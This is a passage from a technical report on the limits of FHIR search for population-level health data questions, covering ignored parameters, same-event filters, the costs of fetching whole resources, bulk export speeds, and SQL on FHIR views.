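Support varies partly because each parameter takes work to provide. A server usually needs an index to search a field quickly, and complicated searches can overload it. HAPI FHIR doesn't support chains inside `_has`, for performance reasons. Other servers are "facades", which translate FHIR requests for an existing system. WSO2's *Advanced Search*, the documentation for one facade-building toolkit, explains that developers must write their own code to interpret features such as chaining.

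The CapabilityStatement doesn't always show which searches will work. A hospital may keep laboratory results and vital signs in different databases behind one Observation address, and only one database may support a given filter. HL7 acknowledges that FHIR has no standard way to declare this. Azure supports some parameters for only one of the data types they cover. For example, its search for the age at which a condition began works if the record gives a range of ages, but not if it gives a single age.

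A server may also accept a search and then fail to finish it. *Benchmarking Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources–Based Analytics* (Gulden, Kampf and colleagues, 2026) compared FHIR search with two analytics engines on artificial patients from Synthea. One search combined several composite filters with OR to find patients with high values on different haemoglobin tests. The HAPI FHIR server timed out on this search even with the smallest dataset, which had about 1,000 patients. Its database kept one processor fully occupied until the disk space ran out. The team had to reduce the search to a single composite filter to compare HAPI FHIR with another server.

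### Ignored parameters

If a server doesn't recognise a parameter, it will usually ignore it. HL7 recommends this "lenient" handling partly because software between the program and the server may add parameters of its own. It's a risky default for an agent. Suppose a model misspells `status`:

```
GET /MedicationRequest?patient=b&stauts=active
```

A lenient server ignores the misspelt filter and returns all of patient B's orders, including any that ended years ago. If one of those old orders was for insulin, the agent could wrongly report that B is taking it.

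The error is even harder to notice with `_summary=count`, because the response contains only a number. If a server ignores the filter for results over 9%, the manager gets a count of all HbA1c results.

A program can guard against ignored filters by adding the header `Prefer: handling=strict`, which asks the server to return an error for unknown parameters. Azure ignores unknown parameters by default but accepts this header. HL7 doesn't require every server to honour it, so the program should also check the "self" link in the Bundle, where the server has to list the parameters it used. If a filter is missing from that link, the server ignored it.

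An unknown parameter produces too many results, but a server must reject a request with a modifier it doesn't support, so `code:in` should produce an error on Azure.

A search for an unknown code returns no results and no error. The server may add a warning to the Bundle, but it doesn't have to. To an agent, a hospital that uses its own code for HbA1c can look the same as a hospital where nobody has had the test.

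### Custom parameters and reindexing

Hospitals and developers can define their own search parameters, for instance to search an extension or the `issued` field. The server then has to index that field in the resources it already holds. Microsoft warns that this can put a heavy load on the database, and that the new parameter can't be used in live searches until indexing finishes. Firely's *Custom Search Parameters* also tells administrators to reindex after adding a parameter.

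Smile Digital Health's *Custom Search Parameters in HAPI FHIR* explains that a new search parameter covers newly added resources immediately, but older ones only after reindexing. Until then, a count that uses the parameter could include this week's patients and miss most of the others. An agent therefore can't create a parameter for a question and expect it to work straight away.

### Grouping and averaging

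FHIR search can count matches, but it can't group them or calculate an average. If the manager wants the average HbA1c at each clinic, a program has to fetch the individual results and average them itself. SQL, the usual language for querying databases, can do this in one statement.

Gulden and colleagues ran into this limit when counting the Observations for each code. Their program had to download every Observation and group them in Python. A program with a list of codes can send a separate `_summary=count` request for each one, but that would miss any code not on the list and wouldn't help with averages.

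The manager's original question has the same problem, because finding each patient's latest HbA1c means grouping the results by patient.

### Conditions on the same event

Search also struggles when two facts have to belong to the same event. Gulden and colleagues wanted to count patients born after 1 January 1970 who had a diabetes diagnosis recorded at an encounter on or after 1 January 2020. A natural attempt would be:

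```
GET /Patient?birthdate=gt1970-01-01
  &_has:Condition:patient:code=44054006
  &_has:Encounter:patient:date=ge2020-01-01
  &_summary=count
```

Imagine three patients, all born after 1970:

| Patient | Diabetes diagnosis | Other encounters | Should count? | Does the search count them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Encounter in 2021 | None | Yes | Yes |
| F | Encounter in 2015 | Broken wrist in 2022 | No | Yes |
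| G | Encounter in 2015 | None | No | No |

The correct count is one, but the search gives two. The server handles each `_has` separately. It finds the patients with a diabetes diagnosis (E, F and G), then the patients with an encounter since 2020 (E and F), and returns those in both groups. The request doesn't require the diagnosis to come from the recent encounter, so the search also counts patient F, whose recent encounter was for a broken wrist.

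Searching for diagnoses instead of patients fixes the link:

```
GET /Condition?code=44054006
  &encounter.date=ge2020-01-01
  &patient.birthdate=gt1970-01-01
```

Here the server checks the code and the encounter of the same Condition, so only patient E's diagnosis matches. But the search now counts diagnoses rather than patients, so if a hospital records diabetes again at each visit, a patient with three visits is counted three times. The program has to fetch the Conditions and count the distinct patients itself, although `_elements=subject` can keep the results short.

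The same mistake can affect the insulin check. One `_has` for insulin orders and another for active orders would match a patient with an old insulin order and an active metformin order. Subtracting that patient would make the manager's count too low. Searching for MedicationRequests with both filters avoids this, because both then apply to the same order.

A composite parameter can also match two linked facts together, such as an HbA1c code and its value. But HL7 defines only certain combinations, and R4 has none for a diagnosis and the date of its encounter. For more complex cases, HL7 suggests `_filter` or "named queries", which are custom searches predefined by a server's developers. Azure supports neither, so a program meant to work at many hospitals can't rely on them.

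### Changes in R5 and R6

R5 makes search more convenient but leaves these gaps. Its new `_maxresults` parameter limits the total number of matches, whereas `_count` limits only the number on each page. Another new parameter, `_graph`, lets a program request a predefined set of linked resources. R5 also partly fixes the problem with `_elements`. HL7 now recommends that servers always return fields that can change a resource's meaning, such as `doNotPerform`, even if the program didn't request them.

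Some R5 additions may not last. `_graph` depends on the GraphDefinition resource type, which HL7 appears to have removed from the core of R6. R4's search rules are safer because most were already normative, which means R6 isn't allowed to break them.

The first full R6 ballot, which preceded this summer's ballot, kept `_filter`, named queries and `_has`. HL7 still described `_has` as "limited support for reverse chaining", and none of the search parameters common to all resources supported grouping or averaging. Programs that work around these gaps in R4 will probably still need to in R6.

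## What fetching whole resources costs as patient numbers grow

When FHIR search can't express a question, a program can fetch every resource that might matter and work out the answer itself. Most agents that researchers have tested rely on this method, called whole-resource retrieval. It requires little knowledge of search parameters or local codes, and it often works well for one patient. But it can take hours over a hospital's whole population and produce far more text than any model can process.

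### Three ways to fetch everything

The narrowest version asks for all resources of one type for one patient:

```
GET /Observation?patient=b
```

This returns patient B's HbA1c results along with every blood pressure reading, weight and other measurement on the server.

The `$everything` operation goes further and returns the patient's record across all resource types. An operation is a named function on a FHIR server, marked with a dollar sign, for tasks that ordinary searches don't cover:

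```
GET /Patient/b/$everything
```

Under HL7's R4 definition, *Operation-patient-everything*, the server should return at least every resource in the patient's compartment and anything those resources refer to. Medications are outside the compartment, but the server returns them because the patient's orders refer to them. A program can limit the response to certain resource types, care within a date range, or resources updated since its last request.

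The server puts the entire record in one Bundle unless the program asks for pages. HL7 notes that paging is slower but may be necessary to keep the program or the server from running out of memory.

A request that doesn't specify a patient, such as `GET /Patient/$everything`, covers every patient the user is allowed to see. That might be a family for a parent, a list of patients for a doctor, or the whole hospital for an administrator. A server can reject such a request or require the data to be prepared in the background. HL7's *Example OperationDefinition/Patient-everything (Narrative)*, a draft of R6, still allows both.

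The broadest version asks for all resources of a type for everyone:

```
GET /Observation
```

A program that uses only FHIR search to average or group results over a population usually ends up fetching whole resources, perhaps with a filter or two.

### A simple cost model

Three quantities give a rough idea of the cost:

```
requests     = resources ÷ page size, rounded up
bytes        = resources × average size of a resource
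model tokens = resources × average model tokens per resource
```

The last one matters only if the language model reads the resources. If ordinary code processes them, the model may need to read only the final number.

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) reports that real hospital patients in the MIMIC-IV demo data average about 9,000 resources and 3 million model tokens each, or roughly 330 tokens per resource. At 1,000 resources per page, a program needs only nine requests to fetch an average patient's record, but a model with a context window of a million tokens could read only a third of it. The amount of text therefore becomes a problem with the first patient, long before the number of requests does.

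The largest data set in Gulden and colleagues' benchmark of FHIR search against analytics engines has 60,168,356 Observations for 115,153 artificial patients from Synthea. Fetching all the Observations at 1,000 per page takes 60,169 requests. The JSON files for the whole data set total 73 GB, or about 1 kB per resource, so the Observations alone are around 60 GB.

Smaller pages require many more requests. Medplum, a platform for building health software, allows up to 1,000 resources per page but returns 20 by default. Canvas Medical, an American vendor of health record software, gives a maximum of 100 in *Pagination*, which would raise the total to 601,684 requests. If each request adds a tenth of a second, the delay is nearly 17 hours, compared with an hour and 40 minutes for pages of 1,000.

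A program can't always save time by fetching several pages at once. On Google's FHIR service, for example, it has to fetch the pages in order, according to Google Cloud's *Implementing pagination and search totals with FHIR search*. The program could instead split the search by date and run a separate search for each month at the same time.

Fetching data patient by patient takes at least one request per patient. The average Synthea patient has 522 Observations, which fill only about half a page, so looping over all 115,153 patients would take at least 115,153 requests, nearly twice as many as one long search. Lee and colleagues left multi-patient questions out of their benchmark because fetching the data would have taken up most of the testing time.

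### Why the two data sets differ so much

A MIMIC patient has about 9,000 resources, while a patient in Gulden and colleagues' largest data set has about 620. Most of the difference probably comes from the kind of care. MIMIC covers people in hospital, many of them in intensive care, where staff and machines record measurements around the clock. Recording one patient's heart rate every hour for five days creates 120 Observations. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV Clinical Database Demo on FHIR 2.1.0* lists separate files for charted measurements, fluid output, intensive care procedures and vital signs from the emergency department. Synthea generates a general population, most of whom spend little time in hospital.

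The two counts also cover different resource types. Gulden and colleagues' total includes only Patient, Condition, Observation and Encounter resources, so it has no medication orders, while the MIMIC figure covers every type.

The number of resources also grows with the length of patients' histories. *CQL Performance*, from the developers of the Blaze FHIR server, describes two Synthea data sets with 100,000 patients each. The one with ten years of history has 59 million Observations, and the one with full histories has 191 million.

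Neither average will necessarily hold at another hospital. Multiplying the MIMIC figure by the number of people who have ever visited an outpatient clinic would greatly overstate the total, and the Synthea figure could be far too low for a group of very sick patients. A program can easily get the actual number of matching resources by sending the search with `_summary=count` before it fetches anything.

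### The cost of the diabetes question

Suppose the manager's 20,000 patients with type 2 diabetes, with 20 HbA1c results each, attend a hospital the size of the largest Synthea data set. Using 522 Observations per patient, 1 kB per resource and 330 model tokens per resource, the costs look roughly like this:

| What the program fetches | Resources | Pages of 1,000 | JSON | Model tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
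| All Observations for everyone | 60 million | 60,000 | 60 GB | 20 billion |
| All Observations for patients with diabetes | 10 million | 10,000 | 10 GB | 3.5 billion |
| Only their HbA1c results | 400,000 | 400 | 0.4 GB | 130 million |

Filtering by patient and test code cuts the amount of data to fetch by a factor of 150. A program can download the resulting 400 pages in minutes, so the number of requests and the download size are no longer serious obstacles. But the pages still contain 130 million tokens, far too many for a model to read, so a program also has to find each patient's latest result.

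### How Gulden and colleagues tested the alternatives

The benchmark by Gulden and colleagues, published in *JMIR Medical Informatics* in July 2026, compares three ways of analysing the same FHIR data:

- FHIR-PYrate, a Python library, searches a FHIR server, downloads the results and processes them on the user's side.
- Pathling is a library for analysing FHIR data. It uses Apache Spark, a system for processing large data sets.
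- Trino is a general-purpose engine that runs SQL queries.

Pathling and Trino read the same tables, which the team had made from the FHIR resources in advance. FHIR-PYrate sent its searches to Blaze, an open-source server. Kiel, Kussel and colleagues (2026) write in *Blaze* that the server was first built for a German cancer research network, to help researchers check how many patients at different hospitals might suit a study.

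Everything ran on one rented virtual machine with 32 virtual processors, 128 GB of memory and a 600 GB solid-state drive. The team generated five data sets with Synthea, which produces slightly more patients than the number requested:

| Records requested | Patients | Observations | All resources | JSON size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,144 | 515,968 | 618,104 | 653 MB |
| 5,000 | 5,760 | 2,963,729 | 3,511,522 | 3.6 GB |
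| 10,000 | 11,481 | 5,915,941 | 7,013,150 | 7.2 GB |
| 50,000 | 57,538 | 30,371,746 | 35,952,951 | 37 GB |
| 100,000 | 115,153 | 60,168,356 | 71,285,064 | 73 GB |

Each system did three kinds of task. For counting, it returned only the number of matches. For extraction, it wrote selected fields of the matching records to a file. Counting and extraction used the same three queries: women born since 1970, people born after 1970 with a diabetes diagnosis from an encounter since 2020, and people with high results on either of two haemoglobin tests, one of them HbA1c. For aggregation, each system counted the Observations for every code, as a hospital might for a dashboard showing what data it has.

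The team ran each task ten times and restarted the systems between runs so that none could reuse data left in memory. It also limited the counting and extraction queries to ones that fit in a single FHIR search, so FHIR-PYrate did not have to do the multi-step work that a question like the manager's requires.

### Results

| Task | Trino compared with FHIR-PYrate | Pathling compared with FHIR-PYrate |
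|---|---|---|
| Aggregation, largest data set | Over 12,000 times faster | About 500 times faster |
| Extraction, average | 33 times faster | 2.6 times faster |
| Counting, average | 1.8 times faster | About 13 times slower |

Aggregation with FHIR-PYrate took several hours on the largest data set. If a run took four hours, by these ratios it would take just over a second with Trino and about half a minute with Pathling. Extraction through FHIR-PYrate took more than 1,000 seconds on that data set, although it was faster than both engines on small ones.

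Trino had the fastest average for counting because of the haemoglobin query, which it answered fastest on the larger data sets. Blaze answered the two simpler counts in under a second at every data size, faster than either engine.

The team also compared Blaze with HAPI FHIR, which timed out on the haemoglobin query. Gulden and colleagues suspect that HAPI FHIR translates several composite filters joined by OR into very inefficient database queries. HAPI FHIR also used 379 GB of storage for the 50,000-record set, compared with 44 GB for Blaze, and its database for the largest set would not have fitted on the disk.

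With a simplified haemoglobin query, Blaze and HAPI FHIR were about equally fast on small counts, and Blaze was faster on large ones. Blaze was also faster at aggregation at every size, but extraction results were mixed. A hospital that runs HAPI FHIR would probably see an even bigger gap between downloading everything and using Trino.

### How much of the gap comes from FHIR search

FHIR search can't group results, so FHIR-PYrate had to download all 60 million Observations before counting them, while Trino counted them where they were stored and returned a short list. The factor of 12,000 reflects this difference and is not a measure of how slow FHIR servers are.

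The server may account for only some of those hours. Blaze's *FHIR Search Performance* reports that downloading 60.0 million Observations, also in pages of 1,000, took about 35 minutes on one machine and 16 minutes on another. The comparison is loose because the machines were different and the Blaze test discarded the data as it arrived. Still, it suggests that FHIR-PYrate spent much of its time processing pages on the user's side. A faster client would help, but even 16 minutes is hundreds of times longer than Trino probably needed.

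Blaze also supports Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a language for writing clinical rules and measures that can run on the server. With CQL, it grouped 37.8 million laboratory Observations by code in 280 seconds, according to Blaze. So a FHIR server can group a large data set in minutes if it supports a suitable language. But CQL isn't part of FHIR search, and an agent can't assume that a hospital's server supports it.

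The ratios also depend on the setup. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking FHIR-Based Analytics* (Gulden, Kampf and colleagues, 2025), reported that Trino led by 3,079 times in aggregation and Pathling by 197, on a data set of similar size. Trino's average lead in counting was 16 times, compared with 1.8 in the final version. The engines lead by a huge margin in aggregation in both versions, but the counting results are much less stable.

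The timings exclude data preparation. Converting the largest data set into tables took 1 hour and 26 minutes, so for a single question, this approach saves a fairly modest amount of time compared with a download of several hours. For a dashboard that people use every day, the conversion soon saves more time than it took. However, the tables are a snapshot, and someone has to update them as new results arrive.

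Running everything on one machine probably favoured FHIR-PYrate, since there was no real network to slow down its 60,000 requests. But FHIR-PYrate can fetch different date ranges in parallel, which the team didn't do. Trino and Pathling can also spread their work over many machines, which this test couldn't measure. The artificial data further limits the results, because real hospital data has local codes, missing units and some enormous records.

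One co-author works for the research centre that develops Pathling. Gulden and colleagues state that this person had no part in designing or choosing the queries. Trino also outperformed Pathling in aggregation and extraction, and Blaze outperformed it in counting, so I see little sign of bias in Pathling's favour.

### Transactional and analytic systems

Most FHIR servers are transactional systems. They handle many small jobs, such as opening one patient's chart or adding one blood test, and each change either completes fully or has no effect. They store each resource whole and use indexes to find it quickly among millions.

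Trino and Pathling are analytic systems, designed to read a few fields from a very large number of records. The tables in the benchmark store each field separately. Here are three HbA1c results in both layouts:

```
By record:   {A, HbA1c, 7.4}   {B, HbA1c, 9.6}   {C, HbA1c, 9.9}

By column:   patient   A, B, C
             code      HbA1c, HbA1c, HbA1c
             value     7.4, 9.6, 9.9
```

To count results by code, an analytic engine reads only the code column. Columns also compress well because their values repeat often. The tables for the largest data set took up 11 GB, while Blaze used 84 GB, partly because Blaze also stores indexes and past versions of resources.

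A FHIR server has the advantage when a doctor looks up one patient, because it can go straight to that patient's record, while an analytic engine may have to read through a whole column to find it. FHIR servers also control who can see which data, log each access and accept updates. Gulden and colleagues give these as reasons to keep using FHIR servers for patient-level work, and argue only against relying on one alone for large population studies.

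### Rare and common codes

The best system also depends on a filter's selectivity, the share of stored resources it lets through. Gulden and colleagues tested this by counting Observations with five very common codes, which matched 9,188,358 resources, or 15.3% of the total, and then with five rare codes, which matched 394.

Blaze was much faster with the rare codes than with the common ones. Trino took almost the same time for both, and Pathling's times were also similar, probably because both engines read the whole table regardless of how many rows match. When the team searched for the rare and common codes together, Blaze was nearly as slow as with the common codes alone, so adding one common code to a long list of rare ones can make the search much slower.

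Blaze's own tests show the same pattern. On one machine, counting 115,000 matches for one code took 0.06 seconds, while counting 2.7 million matches for another took 1.34 seconds.

Adding a filter doesn't always save time, though. In another of Blaze's tests, downloading all 10.1 million Observations with a certain code took 148 seconds. Downloading only the 549,000 from 2013, about a twentieth of the data, took 346 seconds. A likely explanation is that the server found the code in an index but then had to check the date of each match separately. With a less common code, the date filter cut the time from 7.8 seconds to 3.3.

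The slow search returned 9.5 million fewer resources, so it would still have left an agent with much less to read. A filter can reduce the number of resources returned while increasing the time the server takes.

Requesting fewer fields has a more predictable effect. In the 60-million-Observation download, adding `_elements=subject` to the request made Blaze return little more than each Observation's link to its patient. This cut the time from 35 minutes to 25 on one machine and from 16 to 10 on the other. It didn't reduce the number of pages, so a program on a slow network would still spend a long time waiting.

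### When fetching everything is reasonable

For one patient, fetching all resources of a given type is often the safest choice when the patient has few of them. The average patient in the largest Synthea data set has 35 Conditions, which at 330 tokens each come to about 12,000 tokens. A current model can easily read that many, and the agent then sees every diagnosis, including any that a search by code would miss. Fetching all Observations is riskier because a few days in intensive care can produce thousands of them.

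Fetching whole resources can also work for a small group of patients if code reads them. The benchmark's smallest data set has about half a million Observations, or 516 pages. At small sizes, FHIR-PYrate extracted data faster than Trino or Pathling. For a one-off study of a few hundred patients, setting up a separate analytics system could easily take longer than the download.

If the program already has a list of patients, it can put many of them in one search instead of fetching their records one by one. In Blaze's tests, a search for one code across 1,000 patients returned 28,000 Observations in about half a second. The program could cover the manager's 20,000 patients with 20 such searches, plus requests for any further pages of results, and then find each patient's latest HbA1c itself.

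Sometimes the user wants the complete record, for instance when a patient requests a copy or moves to another hospital. `$everything` suits these cases because the request doesn't have to list the resource types the record contains.

Fetching a whole hospital's data makes most sense when one copy can answer many questions. A research team can copy the data into an analytic system overnight and run hundreds of queries on it the next day. Paging through 60,000 search results is a poor way to make that copy, and Gulden and colleagues suggest that FHIR's bulk export may be faster.

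## Bulk export and SQL-style queries over FHIR data

Bulk export is the standard FHIR operation for copying many patients' records at once. A program sends one request, the server writes the data to files in the background, and the program downloads the files. It can then load them into a database to group, join and average the data, which FHIR search can't do.

HL7 and a team called SMART Health IT designed bulk export with funding from the US government's health IT office, and HL7 published the first version in August 2019. As Mandl, Gottlieb and colleagues (2020) explain in *Push Button Population Health*, the designers kept requests broad and made them run in the background to limit the load on hospitals' record systems. They expected people to analyse the data elsewhere.

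### From request to files

Suppose the hospital has defined a group of patients called `diabetes`. A program could request their data like this, shown without the encoding that a real request needs:

```
GET /Group/diabetes/$export
  ?_type=Patient,Condition,Observation,MedicationRequest
  &_typeFilter=Observation?code=LOINC|4548-4
Prefer: respond-async
```

The `Prefer` header asks the server to work in the background. HL7's *Bulk Data Access IG*, the implementation guide for bulk export, sets out what happens next:

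1. The server accepts the job with the status code 202 and gives the program an address for checking progress.
2. The program checks that address at intervals. While the job runs, the server answers 202 again, sometimes with a percentage and a suggested wait.
3. When the files are ready, the server answers 200 with a manifest, a short JSON document that lists them.
4. The program downloads the files before they expire.

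A shortened manifest might look like this, with file names in place of full web addresses:

```json
{
  "transactionTime": "2026-12-05T02:00:00Z",
  "output": [
    { "type": "Patient", "url": "patient_1.ndjson" },
    { "type": "Observation", "url": "observation_1.ndjson" },
    { "type": "Observation", "url": "observation_2.ndjson" }
  ],
  "error": []
}
```

Each file normally contains one type of resource in NDJSON (newline-delimited JSON), with a complete resource on every line:

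```
{"resourceType":"Observation","id":"hba1c-b-1", ...}
{"resourceType":"Observation","id":"hba1c-b-2", ...}
```

A program can process such a file one line at a time without holding the whole file in memory, and several machines can work on different files at once.

The `transactionTime` is the moment the data describes. The server should leave out anything that changed later, so the data doesn't shift during the download as it can when a program pages through search results. If an export succeeds only in part, the server lists the problems in separate error files, and a program that ignores them could mistake the partial export for a complete one.

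### Groups and filters

HL7 defines three scopes for an export:

| Request | What it covers |
|---|---|
| `/Patient/$export` | All patients |
| `/Group/diabetes/$export` | The members of one group |
| `/$export` | Everything on the server, including data about no particular patient |

A server may not offer every kind of bulk export. Oracle's health record service supports only group export, according to Oracle's *Bulk Data Access*. HL7 lets each vendor decide how to define a group. At a hospital that uses software from Epic, a large American vendor, staff first define a registry of patients and then have Epic's support team connect it to a FHIR group. An agent therefore can't count on being able to create a new group while answering a question.

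Filters reduce what goes into the files:

| Parameter | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| `_type` | The listed resource types |
| `_since` and `_until` | Resources that changed after or before a given time |
| `_typeFilter` | Resources that match a FHIR search |

`_since` and `_until` filter records by when they were last changed. If a laboratory corrects a 2019 result this week, an export of everything changed since last month includes it. To select results by the date of the blood test, a program needs a search expression, such as `_typeFilter=Observation?date=ge2026-01-01`.

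Each `_typeFilter` applies to only one resource type, so limiting the Patient file to adults doesn't remove children's results from the Observation file. Servers don't have to support `_typeFilter`, and HL7 tells developers to expect that some will ignore it. In that case, the program receives every Observation and has to pick out the HbA1c results itself.

Drug names can also be missing from an export. Medication resources don't belong to any one patient, and HL7 allows but doesn't require servers to include them in a group export. If an exported order points to a Medication that isn't in the files, the program can't tell whether the drug is insulin.

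### Measured speeds

Bulk export can be extremely fast. Essaid, Andre and colleagues (2023), in *MENDS-on-FHIR*, tested it for an American network that monitors chronic diseases. They exported over 1.1 billion resources, covering 3.24 million patients, in about 30 minutes. (The paper's abstract gives 1.13 trillion, but its counts for each resource type add up to 1.13 billion.) Loading the FHIR server beforehand and importing the files afterwards took much longer:

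| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Extract data from a research database | 30 minutes |
| Convert it to FHIR and load the FHIR server | 39 hours |
| Run the bulk export | 30 minutes |
| Import the files into the monitoring database | 80 hours |

Essaid and colleagues had found that hospitals' own bulk export services were not widely ready for production use, so they loaded data from a research database at the University of Colorado into a dedicated FHIR server. They suggest that exports may burden hospital servers less than people expect, but their evidence for this is weak because no clinicians were using the server.

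Speeds at working hospitals were far lower. Jones, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in *Real World Performance of the 21st Century Cures Act Population Level Application Programming Interface*, tested five American sites between April and September 2023. Three used Epic, one used Cerner (now part of Oracle), and the fifth was a health information exchange, an organisation that pools records from many providers. The last column below extends the measured speeds to the 60 million Observations in the largest Synthea data set:

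| Source of the data | Resources per minute | Time for 60 million |
|---|---|---|
| Three Epic sites | 1,555–2,500 | 17–27 days |
| Cerner site | Over 8,000 | About 5 days |
| Health information exchange | 12,000 | 3.5 days |
| MENDS-on-FHIR | About 38 million | Under 2 minutes |

Part of the gap arises because the health information exchange translated its database rows into FHIR during the export, whereas the MENDS server already held FHIR resources. Even if the 39 hours of conversion and loading count towards the export, MENDS handled about 470,000 resources a minute, roughly 40 times as many as the fastest site Jones and colleagues tested.

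At one Epic site, exporting data for just over 10,000 patients took nearly two weeks, and then the program's access token expired, so nobody could download the files. After choosing their patients, sites waited between two and 119 days, 65 on average, before they could make any bulk request. This was the first such project for most of them, so later ones should start faster.

Searching for one patient's data at a time, called "crawling", was faster than bulk export at some Epic sites but slower at the Cerner site. Jones and colleagues suspect that some bulk services process patients in sequence when they could process many in parallel. They note that the exchange built its own export service on a data warehouse in a few weeks, and argue that vendors should export from warehouses too.

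Those tests covered the first generation of these services, but Epic's limits remain. Epic recommends exporting no more than 1,000 patients at once and by default allows one export per group every 24 hours, according to SMART Health IT's *Vendor Tips & Tricks*. The manager's 20,000 patients with diabetes would need to be split into 20 groups. SMART Health IT's *Exporting Data in Bulk*, the guide to an export tool called SMART Fetch, recommends crawling by default for Epic and bulk export for other systems.

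Boston Children's Hospital, which maintains SMART Fetch, uses crawling for all 1.4 million of its patients. *How BCH Uses SMART Fetch in Production* describes bulk export from Epic as unrealistic at that scale. The hospital splits the patients into groups of about 10,000 and crawls 40 groups at a time on a copy of the live Epic server. The export takes a week or two, and loading the data into the hospital's analytic database takes another three or four weeks.

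A group that includes the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), an American non-profit that sets quality measures for health insurers, reports a more encouraging result. NCQA's *Operationalizing Bulk FHIR for Scalable Quality Measurement* (2026) describes an insurer and a healthcare provider that exchanged data on more than 5,000 people. The provider exported from a cloud data repository, and export times fell from days or weeks to minutes. The result is hard to compare with the others because the participants give no resource counts, but it fits the argument for keeping large exports off the main clinical database.

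### Turning resources into tables

After an export, someone still has to turn nested JSON into rows and columns. Analysts used to write their own code for this, and two analysts could easily flatten the same resource differently. The SQL on FHIR specification standardizes this step. Its central piece is the ViewDefinition, a JSON document that describes a table to build from one type of resource.

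This view builds a table of HbA1c results:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "ViewDefinition",
  "name": "hba1c_results",
  "status": "active",
  "resource": "Observation",
  "where": [
    { "path": "code.coding.where(system = 'LOINC' and code = '4548-4').exists()" },
    { "path": "status = 'final' or status = 'amended' or status = 'corrected'" }
  ],
  "select": [{
    "column": [
      { "name": "patient_id", "path": "subject.getReferenceKey(Patient)" },
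      { "name": "taken", "path": "effective.ofType(dateTime)" },
      { "name": "hba1c", "path": "value.ofType(Quantity).value" },
      { "name": "unit", "path": "value.ofType(Quantity).unit" }
    ]
  }]
}
```

The `where` part keeps finished HbA1c results, and each `column` takes one value from the resource. The paths are in FHIRPath, a small language for picking values out of FHIR resources. `getReferenceKey` turns the link to the patient into a key that matches the patient's key in other tables. Software called a view runner reads the definition and produces the table. For the imaginary hospital with four diabetic adults, the result would be:

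| patient_id | taken | hba1c | unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2026-02-10 | 9.8 | % |
| a | 2026-09-15 | 7.4 | % |
| b | 2026-01-20 | 8.1 | % |
| b | 2026-08-12 | 9.6 | % |
| c | 2026-06-03 | 9.9 | % |

Patient D has no rows because they have no results. A result stored as the text "9.6 %" would get a row with an empty `hba1c` column, because this view reads only numeric quantities.

Grimes, Brush and colleagues (2025), in *SQL on FHIR*, explain that the specification deliberately leaves out joining, sorting and grouping, since databases already do these well. Suppose other views, joined together, have produced a table of adults with type 2 diabetes and a table of patients with active insulin orders. The manager's question then fits in one SQL query:

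```sql
WITH ranked AS (
  SELECT patient_id, hba1c,
         ROW_NUMBER() OVER (
           PARTITION BY patient_id
           ORDER BY taken DESC NULLS LAST
         ) AS recency
  FROM hba1c_results
)
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM ranked r
WHERE r.recency = 1
  AND r.hba1c > 9
  AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM adults_with_diabetes d
              WHERE d.patient_id = r.patient_id)
  AND NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM active_insulin i
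                  WHERE i.patient_id = r.patient_id);
```

The first part numbers each patient's results from newest to oldest. The second keeps only the newest, compares it with 9, checks that the patient is in the diabetes table, and removes anyone on insulin. This gives the correct answer of one patient, B. `NULLS LAST` matters because FHIR allows results without a date, and some databases would otherwise treat an undated result as the newest. A hospital that reports in both percent and mmol/mol would also have to convert the values before comparing them.

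Repeated fields need more care. A patient can have several addresses, and the `forEach` directive creates one row for each. `forEach` drops patients who have no address, while `forEachOrNull` keeps them with an empty value. Counting rows after using `forEach` would count a patient with three addresses three times.

Grimes and colleagues tested whether views work the same way on different systems by repeating a published study of racial disparities in oxygen therapy. They reproduced its findings with several view runners and databases, which is good evidence that a view can move between tools. But a view can still return too few rows at a hospital that uses its own code for HbA1c.

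### Where SQL on FHIR stands

The current release of *SQL on FHIR*, 2.0.0, dates from October 2024. HL7 has since taken over the specification, and version 3.0.0 is in ballot. HL7's working draft makes ViewDefinition a resource that FHIR servers can store and search for. Existing views need small edits but produce the same rows.

The draft also adds a way to package SQL queries as FHIR resources, along with two operations. `$sql-run` runs a view or query and returns the rows immediately. `$sql-export` runs several in the background on a single snapshot of the data, so their results can be joined safely. HL7 suggests that AI applications could use `$sql-run` to get flat tables of conditions, observations and medications as clinicians record them. If servers adopt it, an agent could group records on the server in ways FHIR search can't express, without a separate copy of the data.

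Health Samurai's *SQL on FHIR WG Meetings* (2026), notes on the working group's calls, recorded the vote as 13 in favour and none against on 1 September, with two weeks left. But version 3.0.0 may still take a while, because it depends on FHIR R6 and can't come out before it. The group expected R6 in the first half of 2027, earlier than participants in the gematik workshop heard.

The group is also debating how views should handle value sets. One proposal is to load each value set as an ordinary table, so a query for insulin orders can join against a list of insulin codes. Guillermo Rodríguez of Health Samurai estimated that the company's version of this approach covers about 80% of cases. SNOMED CT codes that combine several concepts in one expression still need specialised terminology software. Another participant, Michael Campbell, warned that a hospital's quality score can change from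 year to year simply because someone updated the value set, so the system has to record which version each query used.

### How Pathling and Trino read the data

Pathling and Trino, the two analytic engines in the benchmark by Gulden and colleagues, used the same files. Pathling's server first converted the JSON to Parquet, a column-based file format, with one table for each resource type. A layer called Delta Lake tracks which Parquet files make up the current version of each table. The files were stored in object storage, the kind cloud providers rent out, with no database server in front of them.

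Trino takes SQL, finds the files for the tables in the query and reads the columns it needs. Pathling accepts FHIRPath as well as SQL, so an analyst can refer to FHIR fields by their usual paths. Because storage is separate from the query engine, a hospital can switch engines and keep its files.

Pathling built the tables for the largest data set in about a third of the 4 hours and 23 minutes that the Blaze server needed to load it. The comparison favours Pathling because it used a bulk import, while Blaze received one patient's record at a time.

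Pathling uses its own layout for these tables. Gulden and colleagues note that no standard exists for encoding FHIR resources as tables, so SQL written directly for Pathling's files may fail on tables from another tool. ViewDefinitions reduce this problem because queries depend on the view's columns, and each runner handles its own storage.

### Clinical Quality Language

Clinical Quality Language (CQL), which Blaze's developers used to group laboratory results by code, is an HL7 standard. Its official version is 1.5.3, and HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification* (2025) is a ballot draft of version 2. In simplified form, the test for poorly controlled diabetes might be:

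```
context Patient

define "Latest HbA1c":
  Last([Observation: "HbA1c tests"] O sort by effective)

define "Poorly controlled":
  "Latest HbA1c".value > 9 '%'
```

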